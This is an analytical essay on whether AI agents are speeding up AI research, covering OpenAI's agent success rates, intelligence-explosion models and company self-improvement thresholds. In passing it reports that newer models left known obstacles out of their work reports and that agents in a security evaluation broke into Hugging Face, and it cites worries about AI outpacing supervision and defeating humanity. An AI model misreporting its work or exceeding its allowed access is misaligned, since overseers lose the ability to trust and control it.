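Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, all for August to October.

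This result is odd given Karpathy's theory that AI masters what a computer can verify, since code is the standard example of verifiable work and a summary for colleagues is not. The code may be harder because it has to fit into a large private system under heavy load, where passing a test is weaker evidence of success than it is on a benchmark. The classifier may also grade prose more leniently, because a mediocre summary is harder to spot than broken code. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the second would mean that the real gap is smaller than the table suggests.

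### Half a job, ten times faster

An uneven set of abilities limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up of the whole is

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If agents did half of a researcher's 40-hour week ten times as fast, that half would shrink from 20 hours to 2. The week's work would then take 22 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Making the automated half instantaneous would save only another two hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. The other half would now take up 91 per cent of the researcher's time, and cutting it from 20 hours to 16 would save four hours. OpenAI similarly warns that the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck.

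The formula assumes the agent always succeeds at its half. With OpenAI's success rates, the gain also depends on how long it takes to brief an agent and check its work. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, briefing and checking take 15 minutes, and the person starts from scratch if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (monitoring) | 0.88 hours | 3.4 times |
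| 35% (launching) | 2.2 hours | 1.4 times |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.5 hours | 1.2 times |

Someone who spends equal time on all three would get through the work about 1.6 times as fast. For serving code, the agent stops saving time once briefing and checking take more than 45 minutes, which is a quarter of three hours. The example is a little pessimistic, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and a quick correction may fix it. But checking can easily take longer than 15 minutes. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they have to review closely before using it in larger experiments, and TechRadar mentions work that seemed finished but contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

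Agents also create work and delays that success rates for individual tasks don't measure. The time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because researchers moved from other projects. The growth picked up after July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release.

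### Eleven times the agent hours

OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they did in the spring. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

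These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing still adds a full working day to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that a figure from September, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

A survey in the November report comes closer to measuring the value of the work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If a team of ten would trade four colleagues for its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much to it as ten without, and each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people without them. That is far below the factor of 12 in Anthropic's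 Slack poll, though the two companies asked different questions. Asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking for a multiple, but the trade was still hypothetical.

OpenAI's models have improved much more slowly than agent use has grown. iXBT reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, but the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, so the pace may not have risen at all. Some delay between agent use and better models is natural, because a model released in the autumn contains research from the spring. OpenAI also found that each experimenter was running more experiments than ever in August, but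 its supply of compute had grown too, so it is hard to credit the agents. This looks like weaker evidence of acceleration than METR found at Anthropic, although OpenAI had no comparable slow period to catch up from.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. The pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September. Models had helped implement them.

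For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of the same group said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

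This is anecdotal, and researchers may not be neutral about who deserves the credit. But it fits the other evidence that agents contribute least to deciding what is worth trying. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced for OpenAI's researchers. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

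### The research tests for GPT-6.2

Records of daily use mix the ability of the model with the choices of the people using it. OpenAI therefore also gives each new model fixed research tasks, which don't change when researchers start to delegate different things. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the descriptions of five such tests from the system card for GPT-6.2:

- Internal Research Debugging provides the code and logs from OpenAI experiments that failed. The model has to find out why.
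- KernelGen 1P asks for a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output.
- NanoGPT measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite has the model improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised uses data from machine-learning competitions and ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions.

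Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's result on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from little help with a task to very helpful. The NanoGPT task is similar to Karpathy's autoresearch and to the task on which Anthropic's models reached a 52-fold speed-up, so two companies have seen steep gains on the same kind of problem. Steep gains are easiest on such problems because each attempt takes few resources and the score is clear.

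OpenAI has been running tests like these for several generations of models. An earlier set covered debugging, kernels, training recipes and improving another model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the combined index. GPT-5.6 Sol had also post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. This was a real contribution to the next product, though Luna was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

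Of the five tests, debugging comes closest to requiring the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing, because the model has to decide which of many possible causes explains a failure. But OpenAI sets the question in all five tests, and in debugging someone has already determined that the experiment failed and that the cause is worth finding.

The results show that skill at AI research is partly separate from skill at coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. The two are also very close on the company's capabilities index, but only Astra did well enough for OpenAI to rate its capacity for AI self-improvement as "High".

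According to the same system card, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A researcher who relies on the agent's summary will then overestimate how many tasks succeeded. An automatic judge that trusts the summary could make the same mistake.

### Sixteen minutes

Naam (2026) gets a much less impressive result from OpenAI's data by looking at the length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he reads the September chart as showing almost no change in this length between January and July, whereas OpenAI's summary of the chart was that success rates had generally risen. The essay also argues that the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

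In his November article, he estimates the length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates nine minutes for Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's benchmark implied.

The October data do not necessarily refute him, although success on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Success on long tasks can rise a lot while the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time hardly changes, as a rough calculation shows. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 to 1 on tasks of two to four hours (23 successes to 77 failures) and 0.15 to 1 on tasks twice as long, so halving the length doubled the odds. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. If the pattern holds for shorter tasks,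 reaching those odds takes 3.7 halvings from 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of two and four hours, which gives a task length of 13 minutes.

In October, halving the length raised the odds from 0.54 to 0.85, a factor of only 1.6. Each halving now helps less, which offsets most of the benefit of starting from better odds.

| Length of task completed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
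| 80 per cent of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last figure equals Naam's partly by luck, because it is extrapolated a long way from two points per month and includes none of his adjustments. The general result is more trustworthy. The October data show that agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, but they don't resolve Naam's complaint about reliability.

How much the complaint matters depends on how people want to use the agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks can be very useful if a researcher checks every result, but a process that runs without people needs a much higher success rate. If each of ten consecutive steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole chain succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

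The 80 per cent threshold also has a weakness, which Naam's adjustment only partly removes. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible as written, an agent that completes 90 per cent of the others scores about 77 per cent and misses the threshold at every task length. If researchers kept writing unclear requests, such a measure could stay flat for months even as the agent improved.

Naam also compares his figure for real work at OpenAI, 16 minutes, with estimates from METR's benchmark and the capability index, which are 33 times as long, at almost nine hours. Expertise may explain part of the gap, since a specialist who knows the system might need only a tenth as long as the programmers in METR's tests. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark tasks are about three times as long as the real ones. That seems a fair estimate of how much benchmarks overstate the models' abilities by using tidier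 tasks, though every step in the calculation is rough.

### The "automated research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI said in its September post that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

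The claim is compatible with a success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours because it includes the words "can" and "under human direction". A system that sometimes completes a three-day task, after a few corrections, meets the definition. A system that anybody could leave alone with a three-day task would be much stronger, and the October figures make it very unlikely that OpenAI had one. The company acknowledges that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a model.

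Comparing agents to interns understates their abilities in some ways and overstates them in another. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running 16 copies of an agent at once, which is impossible with a human intern. Some of the agents' help is already good enough to replace help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. In a small poll for the November report, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But a human intern who had failed at two thirds of the day-long tasks would probably learn from it by the end of the summer, whereas an agent's weights don't change until OpenAI trains a new model.

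OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Success rates on tasks that people have already chosen and described are weak evidence of how close OpenAI is to that target.

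## When faster AI research would become an intelligence explosion

Suppose OpenAI or a rival builds an automated AI researcher that needs no supervision. Research would speed up at once, because a company with enough chips to train such a system could run an enormous number of copies of it. For this one-off jump to become an intelligence explosion, progress would have to keep getting faster as the AI improved, even though each new idea would probably be harder to find than the last.

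Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this contest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the company gets no new hardware. If progress still accelerates through better training methods, data and scaffolds alone, they call it a software intelligence explosion. Holding hardware fixed leaves out the slowest part of the loop, since a finished chip design takes about a year to reach data centres. It also makes the test stricter, because real companies would keep buying chips.

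### How one doubling affects the next

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need 1.5 months, compared with 2 months for the first doubling. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Progress accelerates even though each doubling takes more work.

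If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Because the workforce doubles each time, the doublings get faster only if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

The quantity *r* expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With *S* for software efficiency and *R* for all the research so far, both starting at 1,

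*S* = *R*^*r*

The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

1. For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are now available, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

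| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 months |
| 1 | The same length | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 11 days |
| 3 | 63% as long | 11 hours |

If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, any number of doublings would take less than about nine months in total. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely efficient software by then, which is impossible. So *r* has to fall at some point, but the formula doesn't predict when.

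Software can still improve quickly when the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. With *r* at 0.7, software doubles five times in the first ten months, a 32-fold gain. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to what AI now gains in a year from software, hardware and spending together. The loop could therefore produce another year of progress at about today's pace, starting from systems that can already do all AI research.

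### What the record of human research suggests

Decades of human work on software provide an estimate of *r*. If the research effort in a field doubles while the efficiency of its software doubles twice, *r* is about 2. Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several fields, using the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. Its best data come from computer vision, where the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for the other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

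None of these fields is language modelling, although Eth and Davidson mention preliminary work at Epoch that pointed to a value at least as high there. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden take the figure for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, as measured | 1.4 |
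| Up, because efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up, for better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Down, because researchers get no larger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Down, because researchers will have used up easy ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to the first upward adjustment, for which Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings of the workforce one doubling of training efficiency is worth. They chose 2, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and scaled the other adjustments to match, the final value would be 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold between an explosion and a fizzle.

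They allow for this by using a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of that range lies above 1, so their estimate that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate comes directly from their choice to centre the range on 1.2. That choice rests more on a chain of judgements than on measurement.

### When more researchers share the same chips

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

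How much this slows progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The same quantity limited the number of software releases in the study of GitHub. The table shows research output as labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming both have equal weight and output starts at 1.

| Increase in labour | Replaces compute easily (elasticity 2) | Replaces it partly (1) | Replaces it poorly (0.5) |
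|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | Almost 2 |

In the right-hand column, output can never more than double, so a software explosion is impossible however capable the AI is. In the middle column, output grows with the square root of labour and has no ceiling, but doubling the workforce raises it by only 41 per cent. The third step of the derivation then implies that progress would accelerate only if a doubling of research output produced more than two doublings of software.

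Davidson and Houlden assume the middle column and include the effect in *r*, which is why the end of compute growth lowers their estimate from 4 to 3. That reduction looks small. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers in the past, their own equal weighting would cut *r* from 4 to 2, and the chain would end at 0.8. They cut less because they think the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers never got to do more of them. That's a fair point about the past, but it also means the most useful experiments are the hardest for a company with fixed hardware to run.

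Nobody has good data on which column is right. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect ways around the limit:

- Better software makes each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
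- With labour so abundant, AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.
- Research could move towards prompts and scaffolds, which take little compute to test.

One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested is a warning about the second of these, since it abandoned six approaches based on small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that software progress has been about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and 1.5 times for small ones. If many of the best methods only help on larger machines, fixed hardware would limit software progress too.

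Training takes time as well. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the twentieth doubling would have to take about three days, but training a leading model from scratch can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train for a third of the time and still use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model.

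*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes this delay central. Ord shows that progress can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a fixed date. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the AI's ability, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. The numbers soon become enormous but stay finite. The difference between these two kinds of growth might hardly matter to the people living through them.

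### Three years of progress in one

To estimate how dramatic an explosion could be, Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but the company has the same chips and AIs working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so their formula gives software progress about 15 times as fast as before. A survey of five AI researchers implied 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

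Duplicated work also weakens the feedback after the initial jump. At the median values, an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling only 3 per cent shorter than the last, compared with 11 per cent if no work were duplicated. Most of the speed therefore comes from that jump.

The simulation also needs a limit to how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as it does. With values from the middle of their ranges, *r* drops below 1 after training efficiency has improved roughly 70-fold, and progress slows from then on.

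This limit is their weakest estimate. They reason that a person learns with about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime, whereas training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28, so software could improve by four factors of ten before it matches the brain's efficiency. They add another 4 to 10 factors of ten for better data and learning methods than people have. By comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains as large as they assume would be unprecedented.

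After many runs with values drawn from these ranges, they arrive at the following probabilities:

| Progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2, which mostly produced babble, came out roughly three years before the first ChatGPT. Software has supplied only about half of recent AI progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of ordinary software progress.

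The simulation leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress, and pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would slow it down. Davidson and Houlden write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They conclude more broadly that a year of progress at three times the usual pace is likely, ten times is possible, and 30 times would take a completely new kind of AI.

### Cotra's calculation

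Those simulations begin after AI has taken over all of the research. The day after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, asked what the figure implies about the present. Her argument goes like this:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", software advances that give the result of a larger amount of compute. Training compute hasn't sped up, so the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. If each contributed half of the progress before, the total has gone from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5, and multipliers are arriving three times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
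2. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the middle column above, the uplift to labour has to be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, sustaining the same pace takes more labour than reaching it did, so the uplift today may be around 10.

Cotra compares this to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people would have had the same effect.

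Cotra's extrapolation then assumes that the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when a model takes over more of the research, its successor arrives sooner and takes over still more. Cotra concludes that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Suppose, for example, that the uplift doubles every four months, from 10 to 80 in a year, and ideas stop getting harder to find. Multipliers would then arrive 2.8 times (the square root of 8) as fast at the end of the year as at the start. Over the year, Anthropic would make slightly more than three years of progress at the old rate. To reach superintelligence by the end of that year, either the uplift would have to grow much faster than this, or three ordinary years of progress would have to be enough.

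The conclusion rests on several assumptions, and most of them are open to doubt:

- **The doubling is real.** METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. With equal contributions from compute and software, the first two steps turn 1.3 into an uplift of about 2.6, and 3 into an uplift of 25.
- **AI caused nearly all of it.** METR's own guess is about 80 per cent.
- **Labour can partly replace compute.** If it replaces compute poorly, no amount of labour could have tripled the output of research.
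- **The uplift grows faster than ideas get harder to find.** Otherwise progress stays at its new pace or falls back.
- **Nothing runs short within the year.** METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead but isn't confident about this.
- **A higher score on the index eventually amounts to superintelligence.** The index measures tasks with clear answers.

The third assumption bears on the compute bottleneck. If METR is right that AI assistance has roughly doubled overall progress, labour has been replacing compute at least reasonably well, which is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck.

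Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's published report "is missing too much" to support such conclusions. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### A loop that amplifies without exploding

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers of whom two also work at METR, tried to measure the present loop directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of staff and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

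- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point, and nobody has measured it well.

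Given the first two numbers, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research per point. To estimate its actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because people overrate their own gains and labour is only part of research.

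On these figures, the strength of the loop is about 0.56 (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). Each unit of progress eventually leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to another 0.31, and so on. If the strength is *k* and staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.56, progress levels off at 2.3 times its speed without AI. With *k* at 0.9, the multiple would be ten, and with *k* at 1 or above, it would have no limit.

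Doubled progress doesn't by itself mean that an explosion has begun. A loop of strength 0.5, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, would produce a steady doubling. But a loop stronger than 1 would also pass through a doubling as progress accelerated. One year of data can't distinguish the two, so the useful evidence will be whether the speed-up levels off or keeps growing.

Naam is more sceptical. Using the same model, he estimates that *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. At that strength, AI would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

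Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. For the loop to reach the threshold, research output would have to double with every 4.5 points on the index. Anthropic's staff polls suggest that individual productivity doubled over a few months in 2026. If that took four months, it doubled while Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 10 points, a gain of about 7 per cent per point. The two indexes may use slightly different scales and the polls are poor evidence, but even these enthusiastic self-reports put the loop below the threshold.

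AI research could also pass the threshold for an intelligence explosion only briefly, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would become the bottleneck, just as the tasks that agents can't do limit how much they speed up a researcher's week. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. This loop can add to the one that runs through software, but it is easier to interrupt. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects.

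### What METR's report changes

All of these sceptical arguments came before METR's report of 5 November. Cunningham and colleagues published on 15 September and Naam on 27 September. METR's evidence weighs most against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, at least for one company and for tasks with clear answers. His estimate of the loop also looks too low if METR is right about the cause, because the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, a factor of about 1.7, corresponds to a *k* of 0.4.

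That is still well below 1, so the report is consistent with the claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself. The published version also contains little about diminishing returns, and it isn't enough to rebut the objection that AI may be getting better only at tasks that are easy to check.

On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper on the possibility that AI development becomes too fast to control. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is later than Cotra's extrapolation. It is also less extreme, because an AI that completes such projects is not necessarily superintelligent and may still need someone to choose them.

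METR's findings led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier. Mother Jones quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones reports that most people who fear such an outcome still think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

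### From fast progress to superhuman ability in every field

All these calculations treat capability as a single number. To interpret it, Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what six years of progress might bring. Effective compute could rise a million-fold, which would let a company run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. They suggest that each AI researcher might exceed the best human expert by three times as much as that expert exceeds a typical one. They expect such systems to be superhuman in "many broad domains", but not all.

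Cunningham and colleagues replace the single number for capability with two, one for narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and one for broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An explosion could therefore bring solutions to famous problems in mathematics and breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while progress stayed slow in work where nobody can check an answer quickly. They consider this lopsided acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

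The gap might persist because some knowledge doesn't come from computing. An AI could propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but patients in a trial still take months to respond. Negotiating a treaty gives even less feedback. More efficient training helps only if the data contain what the model needs to learn.

The same unevenness could delay the explosion, since Eth and Davidson's model begins only when AI can do every part of AI research. People are still a core part of that research at OpenAI.

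Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument about work in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job. Cotra, by contrast, is concerned about conflict. She expects systems that had been through the full feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons quickly and defeat humanity. If she is right, such systems would be dangerous even if they could not yet do everyone's job.

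The strongest reason to expect narrow progress to become general is that AI research can improve learning itself. Today's models need vast amounts of data and stop learning when training ends. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI built to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Such a system could learn messy work on the job, as people do. But this method would be a new idea about how to build AI, and researchers still credited people with nearly all of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

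## Company thresholds for AI self-improvement

A research loop that will level off and one that will keep accelerating can look the same for a year or more, so a company could easily learn too late which kind it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set thresholds in advance for when AI's role in their research calls for stronger precautions. Shivam wrote in *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* in May 2026 that the worry is more that AI improves faster than people can evaluate and supervise it than that it suddenly becomes uncontrollable. In November 2026, OpenAI declared that a released model had reached the lower of its two thresholds, and Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach its own.

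### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels for each area. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create new routes. For self-improvement, the April 2025 framework defines the levels by what a model can do for OpenAI's own research.

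| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Secure the model and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones |

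OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at the Critical pace. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, steady progress at five times the old speed corresponds to a loop of strength 0.8, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A loop could therefore reach the Critical level without being strong enough to sustain itself. But if progress were still speeding up when it passed the Critical level, the loop might already be stronger than 1.

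Requiring safeguards before release makes more sense for cyberattacks than for self-improvement. Outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a model can speed up OpenAI's research as soon as the company's own staff start using it.

### Why GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High

In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, the first such rating for a model the company had released externally. That wording does not rule out that an internal model reached High earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, stayed below the threshold.

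The assessment used the five research tests that OpenAI gives its new models. According to passages quoted in thezvi, OpenAI places the debugging and kernel tests in an "Initial Stage" and the three tests that involve training a model in a "Secondary Stage".

None of these tests directly measures how much the model helps a researcher, which is how the framework defines High. OpenAI's November poll came closer by asking researchers to choose between the company's newest internal model and a mid-career engineer. Mowshowitz doesn't think the tests alone give a great picture, but he considers them good enough when combined with experience using the model inside OpenAI. He also praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached the threshold.

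Despite the rating, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 November. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version also meets the High threshold. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of models during internal training and testing.

A Critical rating might not delay a model's release for long. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused some work on the model in August, then released it the next month with stronger safeguards.

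### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes a different approach, based on how fast the company's models improve. Cotra explains that under the version in effect since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
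2. The cause is plausibly the automation of AI research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published an assessment the same week, and its best guess was a rough doubling, due mostly to AI. Cotra compared the policy with that assessment and concluded that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold.

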